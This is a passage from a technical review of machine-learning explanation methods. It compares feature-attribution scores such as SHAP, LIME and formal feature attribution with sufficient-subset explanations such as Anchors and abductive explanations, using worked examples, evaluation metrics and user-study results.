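The two-feature model jumps between three outputs, whereas the output of a neural network usually changes smoothly. Létoffé and colleagues therefore construct a family of continuous models with the same mismatch. These models are also Lipschitz-continuous, which means that the change in output is never more than a fixed multiple of the change in input. Both features range from 0 to 2, and one member of the family simplifies to

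| Range of x₁ | Range of x₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1 | Up to 1 | x₁ |
| 1 or more | Up to 1 | 2x₁ − 1 |
| Up to 1 | 1 or more | x₁ + 7(x₁ − 1)(x₂ − 1) |
| 1 or more | 1 or more | x₁ − (x₁ − 1)(x₂ − 2) |

The instance is again (1, 1), with an output of 1. In the table, the output is always 1 when x₁ is 1, whatever the value of x₂. For continuous outputs, Létoffé and colleagues treat two outputs as the same if they differ by no more than a small tolerance, here less than ¼. The only abductive explanation is still {x₁}. If all values are equally likely, the average output is ¾ with neither feature known, 1 with only x₁ known and 5/4 with only x₂ known. These averages are the same as before, so x₁ again scores 0 and x₂ scores ¼.

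This answers the objection that the mismatch occurs only when the output jumps. But continuity also makes it harder to call x₂ unimportant. If x₁ is 0.9 instead of 1, raising x₂ from 1 to 2 cuts the output from 0.9 to 0.2, so x₂ becomes relevant. The zero score for x₁ is just as sensitive to small changes in the instance, as the scores for neighbouring instances with x₂ = 1 show.

| x₁ | Output | SHAP score of x₁ | SHAP score of x₂ |
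|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | −0.19 | 0.34 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 1.1 | 1.2 | 0.19 | 0.26 |

The score for x₁ is zero at (1, 1), where it changes from negative to positive. Someone who saw only that instance might conclude that x₁ did not matter, but they could correct the mistake by looking at the scores for neighbouring instances.

*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) recommends looking at several scores for this reason. In its example, a patient's 50 nearest neighbours in the data include people of nearly the same age, some with positive SHAP scores for age and some with negative ones. The paper accepts that SHAP scores are uninformative without assumptions about the model, but presents a theorem that they become informative if they are stable, meaning that they stay within set tolerances throughout a region around the instance. Because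 the scores add up to the model's output, they can be stable only where the output is stable too, and most models have no guarantee of stable output. Even when the scores are stable, a plot of a feature's scores against its values can mislead if the model is not a sum of separate feature effects.

### Whether the top features are sufficient

People often use SHAP scores to pick out the few features behind a prediction. Watson, Gultchin and colleagues (2021), in *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency*, tested whether those features are sufficient for the prediction. They measured the probability of sufficiency, which has the same form as the precision of an anchor, using altered inputs that keep the instance's values for the chosen features and take the other values from real data. For each k from one to nine, they compared the k features SHAP ranked highest with the best subset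 of k features, which their own method, LENS, found by checking every subset.

Watson and colleagues used 50 inputs from a German credit dataset and 25 emails from a spam dataset. Both models were ensembles of randomised decision trees, and the credit model had an accuracy of 71%. The features of an email were parts such as the sender, the subject line and the first sentence. They report that the LENS subsets had a higher average probability of sufficiency at every size. They give the averages only in a graph, with 95% confidence intervals.

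LENS looks for the subset of features with the highest probability of sufficiency, and SHAP's top k features are one of the subsets it checks, so apart from sampling error SHAP could do no better than match LENS in this comparison. The experiment supports the claim that SHAP's top features are not always the most sufficient set of their size, but it doesn't show that they are usually insufficient.

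Watson and colleagues also connect the two kinds of explanation more closely. They prove that for a yes-or-no model, SHAP's value function v(S) is the probability of sufficiency, so a feature's Shapley value is the average amount by which it raises the sufficiency of the subsets it joins. A feature can have a high average and still add nothing to the other top features. In the second sentence, "nice" has a high score because it raises the output a lot when "good" is absent, but adding it to "good" raises the output by only 0.1, while adding "very" raises it by 0.3.

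Selection methods can also miss the required level of sufficiency. Anchors missed a target of 0.9 on 14 of 100 credit inputs, although its default setting was meant to limit failures to 10%. LENS reached the target every time. But checking every subset is feasible only with a moderate number of features, and Watson and colleagues say that LENS would need substantial preprocessing to handle images.

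## Turning scores into subsets and subsets into scores

Covert and colleagues treat a selected subset as a coarse attribution that scores each chosen feature 1 and the rest 0, which implies that the two kinds of explanation differ only in precision. In *Feature Importance Estimation with Self-Attention Networks*, Škrlj, Džeroski and colleagues (2020) give the same description of the older task of choosing a model's inputs. They add that a selection sorts features into only two groups, whereas scores can rank them all, and that applying a threshold turns the scores back into a selection.

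This view fits the format of subsets, since a row of d zeros and ones can represent any subset of d features without losing information, but it fits their meaning less well. In the income example, where the model predicts that a man earns less than $50,000, the abductive explanations are {Education, Hours} and {Education, Status}. Hours scores 1 in the first and 0 in the second, although the model and the man are the same. The 1 means only that Hours and Education together form an explanation.

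Scores of zero and one also break rules that attributions usually follow. Covert and colleagues list symmetry as one of the conditions for Shapley values, which means that two features that add the same amount to every subset must get the same score. A minimal sufficient subset needs only one of two identical features, so one scores 1 and the other 0. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) explains that selection has to leave out redundant features because otherwise listing every feature would always be a valid answer. Completeness fails too, because the scores add up to the size of the subset and not to a change in output.

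A selection therefore resembles a coarse attribution only in format. Loose wording has probably helped to blur the difference. Afchar, Hennequin and Guigue (2021) observe in *Towards Rigorous Interpretations* that researchers often present attribution as selecting relevant features, and that they do not always define "relevance" consistently.

### From scores to subsets

The usual way to turn scores into a subset is to sort the features by absolute score and cut the list. The user can keep the top k features, keep every feature above a threshold, or keep adding features until they hold a set share of the total score. Conti, Daka and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Alignment and Stability of Feature Importance Explanations via Weight of Evidence*, use the share rule when they don't know in advance how many features matter. If α₁ ≥ α₂ ≥ … are the sorted absolute scores, scaled to add up to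 1, the rule keeps the first k* features, where

k* = the smallest k for which α₁ + … + α_k ≥ τ

They set τ to 0.8 and call the rule a sufficiency constraint, but a subset can have a large share of the score without being sufficient for the prediction. In the sentence-scoring model's second sentence, "The movie was nice, in fact, it was very good.", the rule keeps "good" and "nice". These words account for 87% of the total Shapley value but don't preserve the prediction. The minimal sufficient subset, {"very", "good"}, accounts for only 59%.

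Selecting features with a score threshold requires scores whose size has a clear meaning. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) cites Verdinelli and Wasserman's objection that when Shapley values measure features' predictive power, their size doesn't correspond to anything tangible, such as the percentage of variance that a feature explains. The paper also notes that statistically irrelevant features can get nonzero values, so keeping every feature with a nonzero score doesn't solve the problem.

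Duplicate features cause trouble for all three rules. Suppose a bank's model gives an applicant 6 points if either the application form or the employer's letter shows a steady salary, and 2 points for savings. The applicant has all three features and scores 8 points, while the baseline has none of them. The form and the letter carry the same information, so whichever is added first contributes 6 points and the other contributes nothing. The Shapley values are therefore 3 for the form, 3 for the letter and 2 for savings. The top two features are the form and the letter, which together give 6 points, although the form and savings would give all 8.

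Splitting the credit can also make both copies score too low. If savings are worth 4 points instead of 2, the scores become 3, 3 and 4. Savings now have the highest score, although they give 4 points alone and the form alone would give 6. A threshold of 3.5 would remove both records of the salary.

Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen (2021), in *Shapley values for feature selection*, use toy counterexamples to argue that the axioms behind Shapley values may work against the goals of selection. In the bank's model, for example, symmetry requires equal scores for the form and the letter, and completeness prevents both from getting the full 6 points. These conditions make sense for sharing credit, but a good selection would include only one copy.

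Top-k selection can also fail when there are no duplicates. *Predictive and Causal Implications of using Shapley Value for Model Interpretation* (2020) studies the Markov boundary of an outcome, a minimal set of variables that makes all the others useless for predicting the outcome. The paper proves that a variable outside the boundary can have a larger Shapley value than all the variables inside it combined.

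A lamp with two switches illustrates this. The lamp is on exactly when the switches are in different positions, each position is equally likely, and a sensor reports the lamp's state correctly 95% of the time. The value v of a set of features is the accuracy of the best prediction from them, in percentage points above the 50% that guessing achieves. One switch alone has value 0, the sensor has value 45 with or without one switch, and both switches together have value 50. The Shapley values are 30 for the sensor and 10 for each switch. The top two features, the sensor and one switch, predict the lamp's state with 95% accuracy, but the two switches predict it perfectly. Removing the lowest-scoring feature first doesn't find this pair either, because that feature is a switch.

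The top k features can still be the best set for a different purpose. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) gives a whole subset a Shapley value by treating S as one player and all the remaining features as another. With only two players there are two orders of arrival, so the value of S is

½ [v(S) − v(∅)] + ½ [v(N) − v(N without S)]

The first half measures what S achieves alone, and the second measures what the model loses without S. The paper shows that searching for a subset that is both sufficient and necessary amounts to searching for one with a large lower bound on this value.

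In the bank's original model, the form and the letter score ½ × 6 + ½ × 6 = 6, while the form and savings score ½ × 8 + ½ × 2 = 5. The two copies are the better pair by this standard because removing both lowers the applicant's score by 6 points. In any model whose features interact only in pairs, the Shapley values of the features in S add up to this average. The k features with the highest Shapley values are therefore the best set of size k for keeping and removing combined, even when they are a poor choice for sufficiency alone.

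A cutoff also magnifies noise in the scores. LIME and most versions of SHAP estimate their scores from random samples, so a second run can put a different feature just above the cutoff. Conti and colleagues ran both methods repeatedly on 50 instances from each of four datasets and applied the share rule to every run. Their measure, the weight of evidence, compares the odds of a subset before and after seeing the runs, and it is infinite if every run produces that subset. SHAP produced the same subset in every run for 166 of the 200 instances, but LIME did so for only 21. For five instances from a dataset of mobile phones, no LIME run produced the subset that LIME's average scores implied.

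Conti and colleagues also give a condition for a stable cut. If the scores of features i and j vary independently between runs, with means μᵢ > μⱼ and variances σᵢ² and σⱼ², then the probability that j ties with or overtakes i in a given run is at most

(σᵢ² + σⱼ²) / (μᵢ − μⱼ)²

More samples reduce the variances, which helps separate features whose mean scores differ, but not identical features, whose means are equal. If the cutoff falls between two identical features, the user sees one of them at random.

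### Counting abductive explanations

The opposite conversion starts from a list of subsets. Formal feature attribution (FFA), which Yu and colleagues introduced, scores a feature by the share of abductive explanations that contain it:

FFA(i) = (number of abductive explanations containing i) / (number of abductive explanations)

In the income example, Education belongs to both explanations and scores 1. Hours and Status each belong to one explanation and score ½, while Occupation, Relationship and Sex score 0. By definition, a feature scores above zero exactly when it is relevant. LIME and SHAP both gave Relationship a nonzero score on this prediction, and neither ranked Education highest.

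One objection is that a feature should get more credit for being in a two-feature explanation than in a ten-feature one. Yu and colleagues therefore also define a weighted version, which divides one unit of credit equally among the features in each explanation and averages each feature's credit over all explanations. Education gets ½, and Hours and Status get ¼ each. In their experiments, the two versions gave almost identical results after rescaling.

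Yu and colleagues compared FFA with LIME and SHAP on boosted trees for 11 tabular datasets, using absolute scores. They used Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones, to measure how closely each method's order of the features matched FFA's. Dataset averages ranged from −0.36 to 0.22 for LIME and from −0.39 to 0.27 for SHAP, and the overall average was close to 0 for both. On images of 10 × 10 pixels, agreement with FFA was better for SHAP (0.24 to 0.48) but not for LIME (−0.33 to −0.02).

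These figures show that the methods measure different things, but the differences count as errors only if FFA is the right standard, as Yu and colleagues say in their conclusion. FFA has its own weakness. For one defendant in the COMPAS data, recorded as African American and not Asian, FFA ranks "Asian" as the most important feature, while SHAP gives it very little weight. The dataset stores race as several yes-or-no features, and an abductive explanation has to hold even for records with "yes" for two of them. Such records presumably never occur, but they may partly explain the high score.

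Exact FFA scores are also slow to compute because they require the complete list of explanations. Yu and colleagues estimate the scores from the explanations found so far, so the user can stop at any time. On the small images, the estimates' rank correlation with the exact scores was 0.49 to 0.58 after ten seconds and 0.80 to 0.92 after 20 minutes. LIME and SHAP took less than a second per image. Yu and colleagues leave open whether the estimates always converge this quickly.

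### Corrected SHAP scores

Létoffé and colleagues keep the Shapley formula but replace SHAP's expected output with a value function based on sufficiency:

v(S) = 1 if fixing the features in S guarantees the prediction, and 0 otherwise

When features are added one at a time, exactly one of them completes a sufficient set, and it gets all the credit for that order. A feature's corrected SHAP score is therefore the share of all orders in which it completes the set. Adding a feature never makes a sufficient set insufficient, so no order gives a feature negative credit. An irrelevant feature never completes the set, so it scores 0. A relevant feature belongs to at least one abductive explanation, and it completes the set in every order that starts with the other members of that explanation followed by the feature itself, so its score is positive. In the two-feature model where SHAP gave the deciding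 feature a score of 0, the corrected scores are 1 for that feature and 0 for the other.

The corrected scores also work for classes that are not numbers, and they don't change if someone relabels the outputs. However, they no longer show how far a feature moved the output, or in which direction. They also give no credit to a set of features that almost guarantees the output. If any word can replace a free word in the sentence-scoring model's first sentence, "movie" belongs to an abductive explanation because it helps to stop "very good" from forming. It therefore gets a positive corrected score, although it doesn't indicate the reviewer's opinion.

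The next table compares the three scores on the income example and on the earlier loan model, which approves anyone who has a house or both a job and savings. The applicant has a house, a job and savings, so the abductive explanations are {house} and {job, savings}.

| Score | Education | Hours | Status | House | Job | Savings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FFA | 1 | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| Weighted FFA | ½ | ¼ | ¼ | ½ | ¼ | ¼ |
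| Corrected SHAP | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |

A house alone is enough for approval, while Education guarantees the prediction only together with Hours or Status. Weighted FFA and corrected SHAP give the two cases identical scores. Plain FFA separates them but fails to separate others. If one model's explanations are {A, B} and {C, D} and another's are {A, C} and {B, D}, plain FFA gives every feature ½ in both, and a user cannot tell from the scores which pairs are sufficient. The subsets show which features work together, and all three scores lose this information.

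*Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations* (2023) considers other ways to combine the subsets, including the Deegan–Packel index, which has the same formula as weighted FFA. The paper rules out the Shapley value because its formula requires the values of non-minimal sets. This objection holds for SHAP's usual value function but not for the corrected one. A set is sufficient exactly when it contains an abductive explanation, so the full list of explanations determines every value the formula requires, as it did for the table.

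### The nuSHAP experiment

Létoffé and colleagues estimate the corrected scores with a tool called nuSHAP, which averages over randomly sampled orders. When it can't check sufficiency over all possible inputs, it checks a sample instead. The researchers compared its rankings with SHAP's on 50 instances from each of ten tabular datasets and on 20 images from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. To make the comparison fair, nuSHAP reused the inputs that SHAP had sampled.

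Their measure, rank-biased overlap, calculates the share of features that two rankings have in common in the top one, the top two and so on up to the top five. It weights these shares by 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and 1/32 and adds them, so the first place counts most. Identical rankings score 0.97, or 0.94 for iris, which has only four features. Létoffé and colleagues ranked SHAP's features both by signed score and by absolute value, and the ranges below cover both versions.

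| Model | Mean overlap for each dataset |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | adult 0.31–0.37, corral 0.50–0.53 |
| Decision tree | iris 0.84, mux6 0.69–0.70 |
| Nearest neighbours | connect-4 0.19–0.21, spambase 0.41–0.42, spectf 0.19–0.20 |
| Boosted trees | clean1 0.12–0.17, coil2000 0.05–0.08, dna 0.17–0.43 |
| Convolutional neural network | MNIST 0.0 |

Létoffé and colleagues' conclusion that there is "essentially no correlation" between the two tools holds for MNIST, where no image had an overlap above 0.06, but not for iris or mux6. The tools agree far more than they would by chance on those two datasets, where two random rankings would have an average overlap of about 0.41 (iris, four features) and 0.30 (mux6, six features). Even spambase's overlap of 0.41 is well above the chance level of about 0.03 for its 57 features.

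The overlap also varied widely between instances, which the averages don't show. On the adult income data, it ranged from below 0.1 for some people to almost complete agreement for others. So SHAP's ranking is often a poor substitute for the corrected one, particularly with many features, and a user can't tell from the SHAP scores alone when it is a poor one. Speed is not a strong reason to prefer SHAP. It took less than a second on the smallest datasets, compared with 1.5 seconds for nuSHAP, but 281 seconds per image on MNIST, compared with 49 for nuSHAP.

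### Ranking by order of selection

A search for a subset can also produce a ranking directly. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Where Not to Learn*, divide an image into regions and rank them by the order in which a search picks them. If S₁, S₂, … are the sets of the first one, two and more regions, the ideal order makes the sum F(S₁) + F(S₂) + … as large as possible. In practice, a greedy search adds whichever region raises F most at each step. For an image of class y,

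F(S) = P(y with only S kept) + 1 − P(y with S removed)

The position of a region gives its rank, and the increase in F when the search adds it can serve as a score.

Such a ranking can handle duplicates better than Shapley values do. In the bank's model with 2 points for savings, suppose a greedy search counts only the points from the features it keeps. It picks the form first, which adds 6 points, then savings, which add 2, and finally the letter, which adds nothing. Cutting this list at any length leaves a best possible set of that size. But the letter ranks last even though it is identical to the form, and a different tie-break would swap them. A low rank may therefore mean only that an earlier feature already carried the same information.

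The result also depends on the quantity the search maximizes. If the search also counts the points lost when features are removed, as F does, the letter moves up to second place, because removing both salary records loses more points than removing one record and the savings. A greedy search can also miss features that work only together. For the lamp, it picks the sensor first and then gains nothing by adding either switch, so its first two choices are no better than the two features with the highest Shapley values.

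Chen, Sun and colleagues use both the rank and the gain to train models. A person marks the part of the image that should matter, for example with a box around the object. If the top region lies outside the box, training lowers the value of F for that region alone. For each lower-ranked region outside the box, training penalises any increase in F from adding it. Counting removal matters when two background regions are each enough to predict the answer. If F counted only the regions kept, the second would add nothing once the search had picked the first, so training would not penalise it.

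## Tests of both kinds: automatic measures and experiments with people

Nobody can check an attribution or a selection for a large neural network against a true explanation, because none is known. Researchers can create artificial data from a known formula, but the right scores still depend on the baseline. For real data, researchers mostly remove features and measure how the model's output changes, or show explanations to people and test what they have learned.

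### Sufficiency, comprehensiveness and the deletion curve

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, assembled seven text datasets in which people had marked the passages that support the right answer. Agreement with these marks shows that an explanation is plausible, but the model may have relied on other words. The benchmark therefore also includes two measures of faithfulness. Let f(x) be the probability that the model gives its predicted class, S the words in the explanation and N all the words. Then

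comprehensiveness = f(x) − v(N without S)

sufficiency = f(x) − v(S)

A high comprehensiveness score means the model's confidence drops when the chosen words are removed. A low sufficiency score means its confidence stays almost the same when it sees only those words, so lower sufficiency is better, despite the name.

Both formulas need a set of words, and an attribution provides only scores. Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, note that scores alone don't give a way to predict the output, so researchers commonly run the model on a subset of features instead. DeYoung and colleagues take the k highest-scoring words, where k is the average length of the passages that people marked in that dataset. To depend less on a single k, they also remove the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words and average the drops in output:

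AOPC = [1/(B + 1)] × Σ ( f(x) − v(N without Sₖ) ), for k = 0, 1, …, B

Here B is the number of steps, Sₖ contains the words removed by step k, and S₀ is empty. A plot of the output at each step is called a deletion curve, and AOPC stands for area over the perturbation curve.

The measures can conflict, as they do for the sentence-scoring model's second sentence, "The movie was nice, in fact, it was very good." The model's output of 0.9 takes the place of the probability. The minimal sufficient subset is {"very", "good"}, but the two words with the highest Shapley values are "good" and "nice".

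| Explanation | Output with only these words | Output without them | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "very", "good" | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.2 |
| "good", "nice" | 0.7 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

The subset scores better on sufficiency, and the Shapley values score better on comprehensiveness. The Shapley values also do better on the deletion curve. Removing "good", "nice" and "very" in that order takes the output from 0.9 to 0.7, 0 and 0, so the average drop is (0 + 0.2 + 0.9 + 0.9)/4 = 0.5. Removing "good", "very" and "nice" instead gives outputs of 0.7, 0.7 and 0, so the average drop is 0.325.

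Turning attribution scores into subsets can give selection methods an advantage. An exact search for the set S of k features with the highest v(S) also minimises the sufficiency measure. With the same baseline, an attribution's top k features can therefore at best match that set, as in the comparison of SHAP with LENS.

Negative scores cause another problem. Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, point out that these tests usually rank features by absolute value. Suppose a model adds 3 to its output for one word and subtracts 4 for another. With correct scores, the word that subtracts 4 ranks first, but removing it raises the output by 4, which counts as a failure in the test. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2024), in *Beyond Attribution*, avoid this by removing only features that count towards the prediction.

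Selection methods are at a disadvantage on deletion curves because these require a ranking of the features, which a single subset doesn't provide. Many evaluations therefore never compare selection and attribution methods directly. DeYoung and colleagues give no faithfulness scores to models that select words and predict from those words alone, because they regard such models as faithful by construction. But a selector can encode the answer in its choice of words, so this design doesn't guarantee faithfulness. Liu and colleagues evaluate LIME and KernelSHAP with AOPC but Anchors with precision and coverage, which aren't comparable to AOPC.

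Liu and colleagues also use a measure that works for both kinds: how often an explanation correctly predicts whether the model will keep its answer on altered inputs. Their explanations refer to concepts, such as objects in a photograph or topics in a text, and a generative model rewrites the input to add or remove them. For the language model DeepSeek-V3, KernelSHAP scores for concepts predicted correctly 87.1% of the time on film reviews and 82.3% on fake news. Combining scores with sufficient conditions and counterfactuals raised these figures to 90.7% and 87.3%. Across 13 pairs of model and dataset, the average gain was 4.5 percentage points. Liu and colleagues did not test sufficient conditions alone on this measure, so it is unknown how much of the gain comes from those conditions.

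Attribution methods do differ on the ERASER measures. On film reviews, LIME had an average comprehensiveness of 0.187 and a sufficiency of 0.093, compared with 0.129 and 0.097 for attention weights and 0.058 and 0.330 for random scores. Attention weights agreed better than LIME with the passages that people had marked, so they were more plausible but less faithful by these measures.

### Inputs with parts missing

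These measures also share the problem that inputs with words removed are unlike the training data. In the ERASER results for articles about clinical trials, the average sufficiency of gradient scores was −0.138, which means that, on average, the model gave its answer a higher probability from the selected words alone than from the whole article. The deleted text may have contained evidence against the answer, or the model may behave erratically on fragments, and the measure cannot distinguish between these explanations.

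One response is to retrain the model. DeYoung and colleagues contrast their approach with ROAR, a test by Hooker and colleagues that trains a new model for each fraction of features removed. Inputs with gaps then resemble the training data, but the test no longer examines the original model. Suppose a bank's model takes an applicant's salary from the application form and ignores the employer's letter, which gives the same figure. A model retrained without the form will learn to use the letter instead, so its accuracy will not fall. The form will look unimportant, although it was the original model's only source for the salary.

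Training on masked inputs takes less computation, because one network can learn to handle many combinations of missing features. EVAL-X does this with a separate network, so it also measures what the features reveal about the output, not necessarily how the original model uses them. Training the original model on masked inputs from the start would remove the need for a second network, but this doesn't help someone who has to explain an existing model.

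Researchers can also test whether an explanation is useful for a different task. *Minimal Data, Maximum Clarity* (Rayegan and Menzies, 2025), a study of 60 datasets, compares feature rankings by using them to choose the inputs for a separate optimisation program. This avoids giving the original model incomplete inputs, but it still reduces each ranking to a subset of features. It also favours features that are useful for optimisation, whether or not the original model relied on them.

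### The Anchors user study

An explanation that helps someone understand a model should also help them predict what the model will do. In the 2018 paper that introduced Anchors, Ribeiro and colleagues tested this with 26 students who had taken or were taking a machine learning course. The students predicted the outputs of models for income and for re-arrest after prison, and how another system would answer questions about two photographs.

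For the income and re-arrest models, each student first saw ten predictions without explanations, then one explanation, and later two, from either LIME or Anchors. The student predicted the model's output for ten new cases before seeing any explanations and again after each round of them. For each photograph, students predicted the answers to 20 questions before and after seeing an explanation. They were told to answer "I don't know" unless they were very confident. Coverage is the share of cases in which they made a prediction, and precision is the share of those predictions that were right. The table gives the results after one explanation.

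| Task | Precision: LIME | Precision: Anchors | Coverage: LIME | Coverage: Anchors | Seconds per prediction: LIME | Seconds per prediction: Anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 68.3% | 100.0% | 89.2% | 43.1% | 28.5 | 13.0 |
| Re-arrest | 98.1% | 97.8% | 55.4% | 24.6% | 24.6 | 14.4 |
| First photograph | 57.5% | 93.0% | 71.5% | 31.9% | 8.6 | 5.4 |
| Second photograph | 76.3% | 98.9% | 54.2% | 27.3% | 11.1 | 3.7 |

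Students with anchors answered faster and were rarely wrong, but they answered less often. Precision multiplied by coverage roughly gives the share of all cases that students predicted correctly. On the income task, this share is 61% with LIME and 43% with Anchors, and it is also higher with LIME on the other three tasks. But students with LIME also made many more wrong predictions on every task except re-arrest. Anchors are therefore better if a wrong prediction is much worse than no prediction, but this does not mean that they taught the students more about the model.

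Anchors' advantage in precision also depended on the number of explanations. After two explanations, precision on the income task was higher with LIME (89.9%) than with Anchors (87.4%), but on the re-arrest task it was still clearly higher with Anchors (95.8% against 72.9%).

Ribeiro and colleagues attribute LIME's errors partly to people not knowing which other cases its scores apply to. A simulation supports this. They programmed artificial users to apply LIME's formula only when it gave a probability above a threshold, which they chose so that the precision matched that of Anchors. LIME then covered about twice as many cases as Anchors on the income data, but fewer than half as many on the loan data. Real users could not set this threshold, because that requires knowing the model's outputs on the test cases.

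### Hase and Bansal's experiment

Letting participants answer "I don't know" favors narrow rules, because they can skip every case that a rule doesn't cover. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, required a prediction every time and balanced the cases so that the model was right in half of them, neither of which the Anchors study did. The balancing stopped participants from doing well just by guessing the true answer.

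Hase and Bansal collected 2,166 responses from 32 trained undergraduates, using small neural networks that classified film reviews and incomes. They tested LIME, Anchors, two other methods and a combination of all four in two ways:

- In forward simulation, participants studied 16 examples with the model's predictions and then predicted its output for new cases. They studied the same examples again with explanations and repeated the predictions.
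- In counterfactual simulation, participants saw an input, the model's prediction and an altered version of the input. They predicted the output for the altered version, first without an explanation of the original prediction and then with one.

The next table shows the change in accuracy after participants saw the explanations, in percentage points with 95% confidence intervals. The first two rows combine both tests, and the last two combine both types of data.

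| Results for | LIME | Anchors |
|---|---|---|
| Text | +1.0 ± 9.6 | +1.7 ± 9.4 |
| Tabular data | +11.3 ± 8.8 | +5.0 ± 8.6 |
| Forward simulation | +5.7 ± 9.1 | +0.9 ± 10.5 |
| Counterfactual simulation | +5.3 ± 10.6 | +5.7 ± 7.9 |

Only LIME's gain on tabular data is statistically significant (p = 0.014). Even this could be due to chance, because Hase and Bansal tested ten combinations of method and data type. If no method had any effect, ten independent tests would produce at least one result this strong about 13% of the time. The experiment also doesn't show that LIME is better than Anchors for tabular data, because the difference between them is 6 points, with a margin of error of roughly 12.

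Combining the methods did not clearly help either. Accuracy changed by 3.8 points on text and 0.3 points on tabular data, and neither change is distinguishable from zero. Camburu and colleagues hoped that scores and subsets would be more useful together. These results don't support that, although Hase and Bansal's combination also included two other kinds of explanation.

One example shows why anchors and LIME can both fail to help people predict how a model will respond to an altered sentence. The model rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive, and the anchor was the single word "bittersweet". The altered sentence replaced "bittersweet" with "teary" and changed two other words, and the prediction became negative. The anchor could not help because it applies only to sentences containing "bittersweet". LIME listed all three changed words, but with weights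 too small to suggest that the prediction would change.

### Later comparisons

Later studies have not consistently reproduced the high precision of the Anchors study. In *ReX* (2022), 19 people predicted a text model's output and could answer "I don't know". Standard Anchors gave 48.3% precision and 43.9% coverage, compared with 87.3% and 68.8% for an extended version that adds temporal information to the rules. Some participants ignored the limits on sentence length and applied rules to cases the rules did not cover.

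Liu and colleagues found a smaller advantage for sufficient conditions. In their study (version revised in February 2026), 18 graduate students saw a photograph, an image model's label for it and either concept scores from a method called EAC or a concept-based anchor. The students then judged whether five altered photographs would get the same label. When they said yes, they were right 72.0% of the time with anchors and 63.9% with scores, and they said yes about equally often (60.0% and 57.0%). But the question suits anchors, which state when a label will stay the same. The two explanations also came from different methods, so their form may not be the only reason for the gap.

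There is little evidence that either kind reliably improves predictions when people have to answer every time. *MaNtLE* (2023) followed Hase and Bansal's design with models of the income data. LIME improved participants' predictions in 15% of cases and worsened them in 38%, while Anchors improved them in 19% and worsened them in 31%. This conflicts with LIME's gain in Hase and Bansal's experiment. Both kinds did worse than the paper's own method, which writes explanations in ordinary language and improved predictions in 46% of cases.

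Helping people make good decisions is a different goal from helping them predict the model. Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, asked 288 people to approve or reject eight loan applications each. Participants were divided among six conditions, including no AI, AI predictions alone, predictions with SHAP scores and predictions with Anchors. The AI was right in five of the eight cases. SHAP had a positive estimated effect on decision accuracy (p = 0.035), but the result missed the 0.01 threshold that Cau and Spano had set because they were testing several hypotheses. They reported no such effect for Anchors. The study therefore gives no firm reason to prefer either kind of explanation for helping people make decisions.

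People's preferences differ between studies too. Of the 26 students in the Anchors study, 21 preferred anchors to LIME, whereas the clinicians interviewed for *Clinicians' Voice* (2024) tended to prefer importance scores to rules. Preferences may also be a poor guide to usefulness. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that participants predicted the model's behavior better when they rated an explanation more highly, although their data could not rule out a modest link.

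Some broader claims for rules rest on argument. *Explainable and Human-Grounded AI for Decision Support Systems* (2024) argues that Anchors work better than graphs of feature scores because they help people judge when to trust a model. It also warns that people may trust a model more simply because a graph matches their intuitions. This is a plausible interpretation of earlier experiments, but Hase and Bansal's results do not show that Anchors are better in general. The times in the Anchors study directly support the claim that rules are quicker to use, but the later comparisons described here did not test speed.

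Researchers now also use language models in place of human participants, which makes larger tests affordable. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that these simulators can predict another model's answer without using the explanation. For example, a capable language model may already know the right answer to a question and predict that the other model will give it. Human participants can do the same, so Hase and Bansal first measured accuracy without explanations and balanced the cases by whether the model was right.

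## Local and global explanations

Most of the methods described so far explain one prediction at a time. A loan applicant wants to know why the bank's model refused their application, but a regulator may want to know how much the model relies on age across all applicants. *A Survey of the State of Explainable AI for Natural Language Processing* (Danilevsky, Qian and colleagues, 2020) defines a local explanation as one that justifies the prediction for a specific input, and a global explanation as one that shows how the model's predictive process works, independently of any input. It classifies 46 of 50 papers as local and 4 as global, an imbalance partly due to its focus on explanations that justify predictions.

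Value functions make the distinction exact. Let f_S(x) be the model's average output for an instance x when the method keeps only the features in S. In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert and colleagues list several quantities that a value function can measure, including these three:

| What v measures | Formula | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| Output for one instance | v(S) = f_S(x) | Local |
| Accuracy of one prediction | v(S) = −loss(f_S(x), y) | Local |
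| Accuracy over a dataset | v(S) = −E[ loss(f_S(X), Y) ] | Global |

Here y is the true outcome, and the loss is a measure of error such as the squared difference. The third value function is the average of the second over the dataset. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) describes a global attribution as a property of the model only, but a score based on the third formula also depends on the data. For example, if a model uses age only for people over 80, age will have no importance in a dataset of students.

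### Scoring features over a dataset

Permutation importance shuffles one column of the data, so that each applicant gets some other applicant's age, and measures how much the average loss rises. Another method trains a new model f₋ᵢ without feature i and compares its loss with the original model's:

φᵢ = E[ loss(f₋ᵢ(X), Y) ] − E[ loss(f(X), Y) ]

Permutation tests the existing model, whereas a model retrained without a feature can use a duplicate of it instead, as in the ROAR test. *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) proposes a third method, SAGE, which takes the Shapley values of the dataset value function. A feature's SAGE score equals its local Shapley values for the loss, averaged over the dataset. SAGE can estimate this average directly, which took 100 to 10,000 times fewer model runs than computing the local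 values first.

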